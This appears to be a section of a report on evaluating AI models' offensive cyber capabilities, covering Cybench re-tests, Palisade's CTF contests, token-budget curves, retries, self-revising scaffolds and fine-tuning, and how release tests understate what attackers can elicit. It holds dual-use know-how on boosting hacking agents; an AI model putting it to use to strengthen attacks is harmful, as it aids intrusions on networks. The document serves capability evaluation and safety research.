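Meta's exploitation tests and the InterCode tasks are small and easy by professional standards. Cybench's 40 exercises come from professional competitions, and two teams tested the same models on them within a few months. Zhang and colleagues ran the first test when they published the benchmark. The American and British government institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. As part of that evaluation, the American institute ran the second Cybench test and included older models for comparison.

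The original version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, solved 17.5% of the tasks in the first test and 25.3% in the second. OpenAI's o1-preview rose from 10.0% to 25.8%. Both teams tested the same releases of these two models. GPT-4o also rose, from 12.5% to 19.0%, but the institute used a later release. Zhang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task, while the institute averaged the results of ten attempts, so the extra attempts can't explain the rise. The institute's average for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also higher than the 20% that Zhang and colleagues got with their best scaffolds when they counted the best of three attempts.

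The models also solved harder tasks. Cybench rates each exercise by how long the first human team took to solve it during the competition. In the first test, no model solved anything that had taken humans more than 11 minutes. In the second, all of these models solved at least one task that had taken 75 minutes, though only in one attempt out of ten. No model in the first test solved an exercise called Crushing, which took humans 20 minutes. The institute's agent solved it in seven of ten attempts with Claude and eight of ten with o1-preview.

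Zhang and colleagues call their scaffold far from the frontier and warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Their agent could take 15 steps and remembered the last three. The institute allowed 100 steps, let its agents remember all of them, and added more tools, including a decompiler. The number of steps probably mattered a lot, because the institute's agents did significantly worse when it counted only the first 15, but going from 50 steps to 100 added less than one percentage point for the new Claude model. Memory seems to have mattered less. When Zhang and colleagues let Claude keep its whole history, its score fell slightly, to 15%, though they ran this only once.

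Some of the rise may have come from the institute's repairs to faulty tasks rather than from elicitation. One exercise, Urgent, took the first human team only four minutes. All eight models failed it in the first test, but Claude and o1-preview solved it ten times out of ten in the second. Repairing the task could explain this change, but so could adding a missing tool or removing a small obstacle in the first test's set-up. Urgent accounts for about a third of Claude's total gain.

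The remaining rise is still large for o1-preview, whose score more than doubled, and moderate for Claude. Both gains are much smaller than those on the easier benchmarks, and the models could not solve the hardest exercises with either agent. Better elicitation did not give them the cryptographic insights that such tasks require.

US AISI and UK AISI expected real users to discover further techniques, given how short their own access had been. The institutes had first tried their agent on separate practice tasks and fixed the problems they saw. UK AISI still had to correct severe errors after running its full test, including a Python tool that kept timing out, and scores rose after it fixed them. It had also tested only one type of agent.

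### Open contests and elicitation bounties

An obvious remedy for such blind spots in one team's agent is to test agents from several teams. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two contests that Palisade opened to anyone with an AI agent. The first, in March 2025, had 20 challenges, prizes of $7,500 and about 400 registered teams, nearly all of them human. Palisade chose the difficulty by running its InterCode agent on older challenges of the same kind, and expected AI to solve about half.

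Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and another solved 18. This was surprising partly because the challenges were easier than Palisade had thought. Its InterCode agent, which it had used to set the difficulty, solved 14 instead of the expected 10 or so. Better elicitation might explain the rest, which is the other agents' lead of up to 5 challenges over the InterCode agent. But teams could choose their own models, so some of that lead may come from the models.

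Preparation time made surprisingly little difference to the number of tasks solved. The winning AI team spent about 500 hours on its agent, CAI, and solved 19 of the 20 tasks. One individual solved just as many after spending 17 hours adapting existing agents, mostly by adjusting prompts. They told the model not to guess flags, to inspect each task carefully before choosing a strategy, and to use tools that language models find easy to handle. Palisade's other entry, ordinary Claude Code with a prompt about CTFs, also solved 19. Because so many agents finished one task short of a perfect score, the contest could not show whether the CAI team's extra 483 hours had improved its agent.

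The second contest, a week later, did show a difference. It had 62 challenges, and about two thirds of them required the agent to interact with a remote machine. CAI solved 20. The same Claude Code set-up that had tied with CAI the week before solved only 5, because Palisade had not built it to work with remote machines. Palisade's two other agents solved 3 and 2. If Palisade had been the only tester, it would have reported a best score of 5 out of 62. This is perhaps the clearest case of a set-up that did very well on one kind of task and failed on another. However, the contest doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect, since CAI may also have used a different model.

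Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) go further in *CAI*, arguing that the major AI companies play down how well their models can hack. Many of them work at Alias Robotics, a security company that benefits when its agent, also called CAI, makes existing tests look weak. The contests don't support an accusation about motives. Palisade wanted to find high scores and still missed most of what CAI could do, so a company could easily publish a low score in good faith.

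Petrov and Volkov propose *elicitation bounties*, prizes for whoever gets the best performance from AI on a given set of tasks. They think modest funding could add an AI track to many of the hundreds of CTF competitions held each year. A bounty pays for results, brings in people who work differently from the evaluator, and lets evaluators compare AI with humans on the same challenges. Spending $7,500 seems good value if it can reveal that a test was far too easy.

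Low attendance may be the weak point of bounties. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI, and none accepted, though CAI's team came forward on its own. Only two AI teams entered the second contest. The groups with the best agents may have customers to serve or methods to protect, and a criminal group is unlikely to publish its agent for a share of the prize. A bounty's result is therefore another lower bound, though a better one than a single team provides. The result also usually arrives after release, so to use a bounty for a release decision, a developer would have to give outside teams early access to the model and set rules that stop them from secretly using a different one.

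### Newer models and newer re-tests

Scores on these benchmarks have since risen a lot, mostly because of new models. In the institutes' 2024 test, the best model solved 35% of the Cybench exercises when given ten attempts at each. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of nearly the same exercises, also with ten attempts at each.

The faults that caused the largest gaps are also less common now. Few evaluators would prevent a model from reasoning or cut it off after ten commands. A 2026 release test with a full command line, a long history and repeated attempts already contains most of what Palisade added in 2024, so the jump from 26 tasks to 79 is not a good forecast for such a test.

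The gap persisted even after testers had basic agents. In work from 2025 that Starace cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already quite capable as an agent, solved 33% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and nearly twice as many, 62.2%, with heavy elicitation. This result covers only one model and one benchmark, which doesn't test hacking.

There are still few cyber re-tests that keep the model fixed. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) uses one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and examines five ways an attacker could improve the agent, including self-improvement. Government institutes have also begun to study the test set-up itself. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports a joint exercise by eight countries and the European Commission, includes an analysis of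 how prompt variations and virtual machine faults affect cyber tests. It treats the models' scores as secondary to these questions of method.

Anyone re-testing a current model also has to rule out causes of score changes that barely existed in 2024. When Zhang and colleagues ran Cybench, refusals were rare and came from only two Claude models. *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026) found that refusals could dominate the offensive scores of the newest models. GPT-5.6's results shifted between two periods when the testers' account status differed, and failures at the company hosting MiniMax M3 lowered that model's score. A later team with an approved account and a reliable host may therefore report a large rise under the same model name without having improved the prompts, tools or scaffold.

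## The case that the gain depends on how much computing is spent

Some researchers think that giving a model more computing to keep working on a task matters more than changing its approach with a different scaffold. On their view, hacking skill is best described by a curve showing how often the model succeeds at each amount of computing per task, rather than by a single level, and a release test usually measures one point on that curve. A tester who stops at 2 million tokens and an attacker who pays for 50 million may get very different results from the same model, even if neither makes a mistake.

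*CT0* (2026), which describes a model built for security work, argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget depends on the budget as much as on the model. Its test allowed one attempt of at most five steps, with no extended reasoning. A low score under those rules would be weak evidence about what the same model could do with several hundred steps.

A tester can draw the whole curve from one set of attempts at the largest budget by recording how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded in each attempt. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the tester has found only a lower bound on the model's skill.

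### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with 50 million tokens for a task can give the model one long attempt or, say, ten attempts of 5 million each. In a long attempt, the model can explore, correct mistakes and build on what it has found. Separate attempts protect against a bad start, because a model that settles on a wrong idea early may never abandon it.

Whether one long attempt or several short ones works better depends on the task. AISI reports that no model completed The Last Ones, its 32-step network attack, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 5 million tokens each would presumably all have failed. But if a model solves a CTF challenge quickly in a quarter of its attempts and gets stuck in the rest, ten short attempts will almost certainly include a success, while one long attempt may not succeed.

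An average over many tasks hides this difference. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Those 50 million tokens are also enough for 25 short attempts. If every short attempt at every task had an independent 5% chance, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, far more often than the long attempt. If the 5% comes from a few easy tasks that the model always solves, the other 24 attempts add nothing. Real test suites fall between these cases, so a tester has to measure both repeated short attempts and single long ones.

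McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several short ones on the same total token budget, but not on their hacking tasks. The closest benchmark they used for this was TerminalBench, a set of practical command-line tasks. With 10 million tokens in total, one long attempt solved 66% of the tasks on average, and ten short ones solved 72%. Below about 5 million, splitting the budget didn't help, presumably because the short attempts ended before the model had made much progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten attempts than with one. If hacking tasks follow the same trend, a release test made up of many short attempts will miss more of each new generation's skill.

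A long attempt also needs context compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier steps. In McFadyen and colleagues' set-up, this happens whenever the history passes 130,000 tokens. The scaffold resends the history at every step, so a budget of 50 million tokens would allow fewer than 400 steps at that length.

Much of that total is repeated text, which providers usually bill at a lower rate. Some testers count it and others don't. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of long runs outside security, argues that on a logarithmic scale this choice shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its shape. The shape can therefore be read in much the same way under either rule, but "10 million tokens" may be a much larger allowance in one test than in another.

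Compaction solves only part of the problem. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains why models that could already write correct commands used to fail at long intrusions. They drifted from the overall goal, lost track of the network layout or what they had already tried, and kept pursuing plans that had failed. A summary helps the model keep track of such details, unless it leaves out one needed later, such as a password. Planning and recovery from mistakes depend much more on the model itself.

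### What 50 million tokens added

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, published results from running a subset of their private cyber tasks on models released in or before November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps by the agent). They found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

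The larger token budgets helped both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were not solved within 10 million tokens but were solved within 50 million.

This shows that a 10-million-token limit would have hidden some skill, but not that the model needed one long attempt to reveal it. Five attempts of 10 million tokens use about as much computing as one of 50 million, and the study does not report whether extra short attempts would have solved the same tasks. AISI also says it ran too few attempts to estimate true success rates precisely and could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. Since old and new models ran in the same type of scaffold, the difference between them probably comes mostly from the models.

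The budgets that evaluators chose before then were reasonable, because older models tended to lose track of the task and more tokens mostly raised the cost without improving results. Even now, more tokens don't always help. When METR reran one model with 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon on a broader set of tasks barely changed.

In AISI's tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. As a formula,

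S(B) = a + b · log₂(B),

where S is the success rate, B is the budget, and each doubling of B adds the same b percentage points. In AISI's example, going from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds 5.4 points. Suppose that a million tokens cost a flat 20 cents, which is roughly in line with AISI's average of $10 for an attempt with a 50-million-token limit. Doubling the budget from 2 million to 4 million then costs another 40 cents per attempt. Doubling it from 50 million to 100 million costs another $10 and buys the same 5.4 points.

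This pattern likely arises because tasks differ greatly in how much work they need. In its follow-up study, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks with the time a skilled human would take. The token count grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. The token budgets needed for a suite that mixes short and long tasks therefore span several powers of ten, and each doubling of the budget lets models solve more of the suite. The pattern must eventually end, because success cannot exceed 100% and a model may be unable to solve some tasks however many tokens it uses.

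The gain from spending more tokens had not clearly ended at 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues drew curves for ten models, from OpenAI's o3 to Claude Mythos Preview, on 71 CTFs with five attempts each, and classed all ten as still rising. However, they set a low threshold for "rising", a slope of at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling. That is a gain of only 0.3 points for the doubling. With 355 attempts per model, two additional successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens are enough to meet it. The result rules out completely flat curves, but some could have been nearly flat.

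Results on models from the middle of 2026 are more uneven. *Beyond Success Rate* replayed completed Cybench attempts and counted any that had cost more than $0.80 as failures. Lifting that cap raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 56% to 74%. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, rose from 76% to 86%, and it was still solving tasks after more than 800 commands, while most models stopped improving after about 50. GPT-5.5 gained less than 3 points. It had already solved over 90% of the exercises for less than $0.80 each, which left little room to improve, so its small gain doesn't show whether more computing would help it on harder tasks.

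### The Last Ones at 100 million tokens

CTFs are short compared with an attack on a whole network, where a large budget should matter more. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports ten attempts at The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens each. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of the ten attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget.

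The newer checkpoint solved the range in six of ten attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that its average number of completed steps levelled off within the 100 million tokens, at a high level but short of a perfect score. The two results concern different weights, so they do not contradict each other. But they suggest that a curve can flatten soon after a test that showed it rising, and that the slope at 100 million tokens may not continue to a billion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, but apparently for the opposite reason, because it had reached the most difficult step it could manage.

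The range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model can use 100 million tokens trying one thing after another. Against a company that watches its network, every extra hour of noisy attempts would increase the chance of discovery. In a real attack, performance could therefore rise more slowly with added tokens, or even fall.

### Longer horizons and a steeper trend

Larger budgets also change the estimated pace of progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above the trend.

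All of these estimates use a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI knew that this limit understated what the models could do, but kept it because it makes old and new results comparable and because, without it, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

In its mid-2026 follow-up, AISI estimated horizons at both budgets, using a statistical fit that accounts for attempts cut off by the token limit. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. It also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. If the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would mean doubling every 2.9 months. This is only an illustration, because AISI fitted its two estimates to different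 periods.

If that is right, tests with a small fixed computing budget understate skill by more with each generation of models. An evaluator who measured the gap between small-budget and large-budget results on last year's models, then added that gap to this year's small-budget results, would add too little.

However, the 14-hour figure is less certain than it looks. When AISI published the 4.7-month figure, the longest task in its suite took a human 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Most of the task lengths were experts' estimates rather than measured times. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task it tested and depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. It is safer to conclude that the larger budget let the best models reach the limit of what the suite can measure.

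The strongest models' results also fit AISI's explanation poorly. AISI argues that a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens. Yet within 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six, so most of these models' failures at that budget must have been on shorter tasks. With only six long tasks, this may just mean that those six happen to suit language models. It may also reflect greater efficiency, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on the CTFs they could solve. A budget that was barely enough for a given task in 2025 may therefore be more than enough a year later.

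Tokens also appear to be only part of what limits these models. According to AISI's power law, the tokens a task needs grow no faster than the time it takes a human. If the token limit had been the only obstacle, a budget 20 times larger should have made the horizon at least 20 times longer, but it grew only about sevenfold. The length of the suite's longest tasks may have limited the measured growth, but some failures probably came from mistakes that no amount of extra tokens would have fixed.

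### The Lyptus rerun

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar comparison with different tasks. Its study, described in Clark's *Import AI 452* (2026), combined seven existing benchmarks, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF, with a dataset of 291 tasks whose human times Lyptus calibrated with ten professional hackers. Clark quotes a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that these horizons assume a budget of 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon was 10.5 hours.

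A token budget five times larger therefore seems to have more than tripled the horizon. But according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short online summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. This gave the model a second attempt at those tasks without retesting the ones it had solved by luck. Some of the reruns would have succeeded with the original 2 million tokens.

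This effect can be large. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p at the small budget and q at the large one, and that the two attempts are independent. After a rerun of the failures, the recorded success rate is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

Even if the extra tokens are useless and q equals p, a rate of 50% becomes 75%.

The effect of a second attempt on the horizon depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, and success follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve. A second attempt with the same 2 million tokens would then raise the horizon from 3.1 hours to about 8.6 hours. On the same assumptions, a combined horizon of 10.5 hours would mean that single attempts with 10 million tokens have a horizon of only about 4.5 hours.

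That is close to the worst case for Lyptus's result, because real attempts at the same task are far from independent. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always solved or always failed about two thirds of the tasks in one range of lengths, and a second attempt can't change the outcome on those. The effect of the larger budget is probably between a rise to 4.5 hours and a rise to 10.5. A cheap control would settle the question by rerunning the same failures with 2 million tokens and counting how many succeed. AISI's curves avoid the problem because they track the same attempts from small budgets to large ones.

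An attacker can also make second attempts, so 10.5 hours may be a fair estimate of what someone could achieve by combining them with longer attempts, but it doesn't measure the gain from longer attempts alone.

### What each success costs

Irregular proposed a measure that accounts for spending, *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts at a task divided by the number that succeed. AISI reports that, at a limit of 1,000 turns, Irregular's attempts cost on average under $1 for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few.

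On a hard task, the cost per success falls as the token limit rises, then climbs. For example, suppose that 40% of attempts at a task succeed, each after between 10 million and 20 million tokens and 15 million on average, and the other 60% never succeed. Tokens again cost 20 cents per million.

| Token limit | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $2.00 | 0% | no successes |
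| 20 million | $3.60 | 40% | $9 |
| 50 million | $7.20 | 40% | $18 |

On their difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular observed that the cost per success fell and then rose as the token limit increased. Below 10 million tokens, all the money goes on attempts that end too early. Above 20 million, the extra money only prolongs attempts that have already failed. AISI and Irregular suggest that evaluators look for the limit with the lowest cost per success, so that they capture most of a model's skill without paying for useless tokens.

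The budget with the lowest cost per solved task is a good guide to what a cost-conscious criminal would do. It is a poor place to stop testing if the concern is an intelligence service that wants to get into one particular network. That budget suits the easier majority of tasks, and the few that only a very long attempt can solve will look like bad value until an attempt succeeds.

The DeepSeek results in *Beyond Success Rate* show how average costs can mislead. Raising the cap from $0.80 to the full $2.10 increased the model's average cost per solved exercise from $1.03 to $1.45. But total spending rose from $30.43 to $48.88 for only about four more solved exercises, so each extra one cost about $4.60. An attacker would hardly notice the difference between $1 and $5 on an exercise of this size. AISI's hardest range, where a median solve cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, is closer to the point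 where price might change an attacker's plans.

### Old skill at a lower price

One objection is that none of this is improvement after release. If a model solves a task with 50 million tokens in December, the same weights could have solved it with 50 million in January, so a larger budget only reveals skill the model already had. On this reasoning, testers should use larger budgets, and there is no later gain to forecast.

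The objection is correct for the budgets in most of these studies. Almost any attacker could have paid the roughly $10 that AISI spent on an attempt with a 50-million-token limit, so any skill that a test at 2.5 million tokens misses is an elicitation gap. People who follow the published scores may mistake that gap for a post-release gain, but only because the first test stopped early.

AISI replies that the price per token falls, so budgets that are prohibitive today will become ordinary. This applies at the upper end of the curve. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to get further than earlier ones. At 20 cents per million tokens, a billion-token attempt costs $200. Ten such attempts on each of a thousand targets would cost $2 million, which some governments could afford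 at release but most criminal groups could not. If the price fell to a tenth, the same campaign would cost $200,000, making the model more dangerous in practice even though no one had improved it.

AISI's horizons allow a rough estimate of how much a drop in token prices would help an attacker with a fixed amount of money. A token budget twenty times larger gave a horizon about seven times longer. If that relation continued to hold, a tenfold price cut would lengthen the horizon about four and a half times. Past 50 million tokens this is a guess, given how the curve for Mythos Preview's newer checkpoint flattened. The estimate also applies only to attackers who run out of money while the model could still make progress with more tokens.

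Lower prices also matter when each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, describes experiments in which agents built more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios, and GPT-5.2 solved all six. Heelan concludes that the number of tokens a group can process over time, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit how many exploits it can develop and how many networks it can break into. If so, halving the price of a token nearly doubles what such a group can attempt.

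The price of a given model may not fall. A company that serves a closed model sets the price and may withdraw the model before the price has dropped much. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its price should fall with the cost of hardware and with competition between hosts. Much of the drop in the cost of hacking, though, comes from newer models that do the same work for less. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones in cyber skill by four to seven months and cost much less to run. A cheap new model that matches an expensive old one makes attacks cheaper, but it doesn't change what the old model can do on a given budget.

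Testers run out of money long before attackers do, because they have to run many tasks several times each to get a usable estimate. An attacker pays only for attempts on the targets they care about and can stop at the first success. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 CTFs would cost about $3,500 per model. With a billion tokens per attempt, the bill could reach about $70,000, and more for a long cyber range. AISI is therefore trying to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks. Until such methods work, a determined attacker will be able to afford some budgets for one target that no evaluator has tried across a whole test suite.

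## Whether cyber tasks reward extra effort more than other work

METR found small gains from better scaffolds on mostly general tasks, while Project Naptime and Palisade Research found large gains on hacking exercises. Both could be right if hacking rewards extra effort more than other work does. The argument for this has four premises:

- An attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.
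- When success is easy to check, a model benefits from repeated attempts and from correcting its own mistakes.
- Attackers can copy or reset many targets, so a failed attempt costs them little.
- Specialist tools can do things that the model can't do well by itself.

Each premise is true of some attacks and false of others, and some of them also apply to work outside security.

### Knowing when an attack has worked

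Repeated attempts help only if someone can pick out the successful one. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small Llama 3 model found at least one correct answer to 82.9% of math problems with 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.4% with 10,000. But the extra attempts hardly improved automatic methods for choosing a final answer. The largest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Attackers less often have trouble telling whether an attempt worked, because they can check whether the flag matches or the target machine opens a command line for them. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with programming, where even thorough tests can miss a fault. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes earlier research in which wrong programs that passed their tests limited what repeated attempts could achieve, so the best number of attempts was often small.

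Benchmark scores don't show this difference, because testers score both kinds of task automatically. In a code-repair benchmark, the model normally can't see the tests that decide its score. A high pass@10 means at least one of ten attempts is usually correct, but a user might not be able to tell which one. In a CTF, the model can submit each possible flag and learn at once whether it is right, so pass@10 is much closer to what an attacker would get.

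Success becomes harder to check after the break-in. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents limited access to a compromised machine and asked them to make that access survive password changes, restarts and reboots. GLM-5.2 wrote valid configuration files in 58.6% of the tasks, but the operating system registered them in only 43.3%. An agent can look for that error, but it can't easily find out whether its access will survive a reboot it doesn't control. Some agents kept their access but damaged legitimate services, which the benchmark counted as failure. A spy who has to find the right document, or go unnoticed for months, may get no clear signal of success.

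### Learning from failed attempts

An attacker can use a clear signal of success to decide when to stop, but not to work out why an exploit failed. The only sign of failure may be a dropped connection. Fan and colleagues built CyberEvolver to measure how much a model gains by diagnosing its failures.

The agent first attempts the target with a simple scaffold. If it fails, the model summarises the log, keeping the exact commands and details such as passwords, then lists the likely causes of failure and rates how far the attempt got. Next, it writes several new versions of the scaffold. It can change the strategy instructions, the rules for using the command line, how the scaffold filters output, and a library of hacking techniques, but the model's weights stay fixed. The most promising versions become the basis for the next round, up to 16 attempts per target.

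The team tested four open models on CTFs, simulated penetration tests and real software vulnerabilities. On average, the original agent solved 21% of the tasks in one attempt, 28% in four and 29% in sixteen. CyberEvolver, which revises the agent between attempts, solved 43%. It used 17.5% fewer tokens than sixteen plain attempts, so the improvement over them didn't come from using more tokens.

This is strong evidence that feedback from a target can help more than further identical attempts. However, Fan and colleagues deliberately made the original agent minimal, which left easy faults to fix. The gain over sixteen plain attempts also varied, from 5 percentage points in two cases to 39 for Qwen3-235B on the penetration tests. There were only 33 of those tests, so a gain of 39 points means 13 more solved.

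Giving the agent written notes from earlier failures helped less reliably than changing the whole scaffold. With Kimi-K2.5 and sixteen attempts, an agent that kept notes solved 43.2% of the CTFs, compared with 39.6% for plain repetition, but it solved 54.5% of the penetration tests, compared with 60.6% for plain repetition.

### What 8 GPU hours bought in the Princeton-led study

The Princeton-led team behind *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* asked how much an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget, without outside information or a stronger model. Its open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, is weak by current standards. The team examined five kinds of change:

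- making more attempts at each task
- allowing more steps per attempt
- having the model revise its prompt after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow, meaning the order in which it plans, acts and uses tools.

The team used three CTF benchmarks, InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF and Cybench, but compared budgets on 36 InterCode tasks, keeping another 54 for developing the agent. In a single attempt of up to 20 steps, the agent solved 58% of the 36 tasks. The team reports that 8 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor, costing under $36, improved this result by more than 40%.

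That 40% is relative to the 58% baseline, so the success rate rose by about 23 percentage points, to about 81%. A 40-point rise would have brought it to 98%. The study's failure counts agree with the relative reading, because an average of 6.7 of the 36 tasks remained unsolved after ten rounds of prompt revision, which is a success rate of 81%.

The comparison is also between one attempt and several. The team made 12 attempts at each task and estimated the benefit of plain repetition with the standard pass@k formula. A task that the agent solved in 3 of the 12 attempts contributes 0.25 to pass@1 and 1 − C(9, 5) / C(12, 5) ≈ 0.84 to pass@5, even though the agent is equally skilled at it in both cases. In prompt revision, each attempt depends on the earlier ones, so the formula doesn't apply, and the team instead counted the tasks solved within k rounds.

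The failure counts allow a fairer comparison. These are the average numbers of tasks still unsolved, out of 36:

| Attempts | Same prompt every time | Prompt revised after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

Nearly all of the headline gain comes from repetition. Ten attempts with an unchanged prompt also reach a success rate of 0.81, and revising the prompt solves only 0.3 more tasks. That difference could be chance, because the two single-attempt figures differ by 1.1 tasks even though they measure the same set-up. Revision may need fewer attempts to reach that rate, since it was almost a full task ahead after five. But 8 GPU hours allow up to 33 plain attempts and only 15 rounds of revision, which reduces this advantage.

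An attacker who can retry still benefits from this gain. But a release test that allows ten attempts already includes most of it, so adding another 40% would count the same gain twice.

Extra effort also did little on the harder benchmarks. Raising the limit from 10 steps to 30 increased the average number of NYU CTF challenges solved in one attempt from 5.1 to 6.8 out of 200, a relative gain of a third but less than one percentage point. On Cybench, the average rose from 2.0 to 2.5 out of 40.

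### Gains that need the model's weights

Anyone with ordinary access to a model can make four of the five changes. The fifth, fine-tuning, requires the model's weights or a company that offers it as a service.

For self-training, the Princeton-led team ran the agent once on the 54 development tasks, kept the 33 successful runs, and fine-tuned the model on them, using five passes for one version and ten for another. The team reports that the five-pass version did better than the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts. But in the study's own failure counts, the original model left 16.2 tasks unsolved on average, compared with 16.8 for the five-pass version and 16.6 for the ten-pass version. It is therefore uncertain whether self-training helped.

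The ten-pass version had a clearer side effect. It did better in single attempts on the development tasks but worse over many attempts, because its solutions had become less varied. On the test tasks, the average number of failures in which the agent got stuck repeating itself rose from 0.9 to 1.8. An attacker with only one chance might accept less variety, but it makes retrying less useful. Self-training also used 7.1 of the 8 GPU hours, leaving enough for at most three more attempts.

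This is weak evidence that access to the weights adds little in general. The training set was tiny, and a better-funded attacker could use reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. Such training can now start from a much stronger model. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performs about as well on AISI's shorter cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a suite of long attack scenarios. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the open-weight model Kimi K3 has now succeeded on some attempts.

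### Targets that lock, log or change

The Princeton-led team separates *non-stateful* targets, which an attacker can reset or duplicate, from *stateful* ones, which keep the effects of earlier actions. Non-stateful targets include a program file on the attacker's own computer and a stolen list of scrambled passwords, while a login page that locks the account after several wrong guesses is stateful.

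Much of the 40% gain disappears if the attacker has only one attempt. In the study's failure counts, the best single-attempt method, a redesigned workflow, reduced the average number of unsolved tasks from 16.2 to 13.2. That raises the success rate from 55% to 63%, compared with a rise from 58% to 81% when the agent could retry. Most of the redesign's gain came from eliminating formatting errors, which fell from 2.9 tasks to none. Newer models make fewer such errors, so they would probably gain less.

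Real targets usually fall somewhere in between, because a failed attempt matters only if somebody notices it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads the defender to shut the attacker out with probability d. An attacker who keeps trying then succeeds with probability

p / (p + d(1 − p)).

If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, the attacker eventually succeeds 77% of the time when defenders react to one failure in ten, and 40% of the time when they react to half. If they react to every failure, the attacker's chance stays at 25%.

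Logging may not make d large. AISI let models search for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems that had the same defences as the live version. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the models' activity as a security event.

Active defenders can make a much bigger difference. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 as an attacker for 60 minutes on two simulated networks, with and without AI defenders. Without defenders, it captured all 6 flags on a network of six machines and 20 of 30 on a larger one. When a single defender had full control of every machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network.

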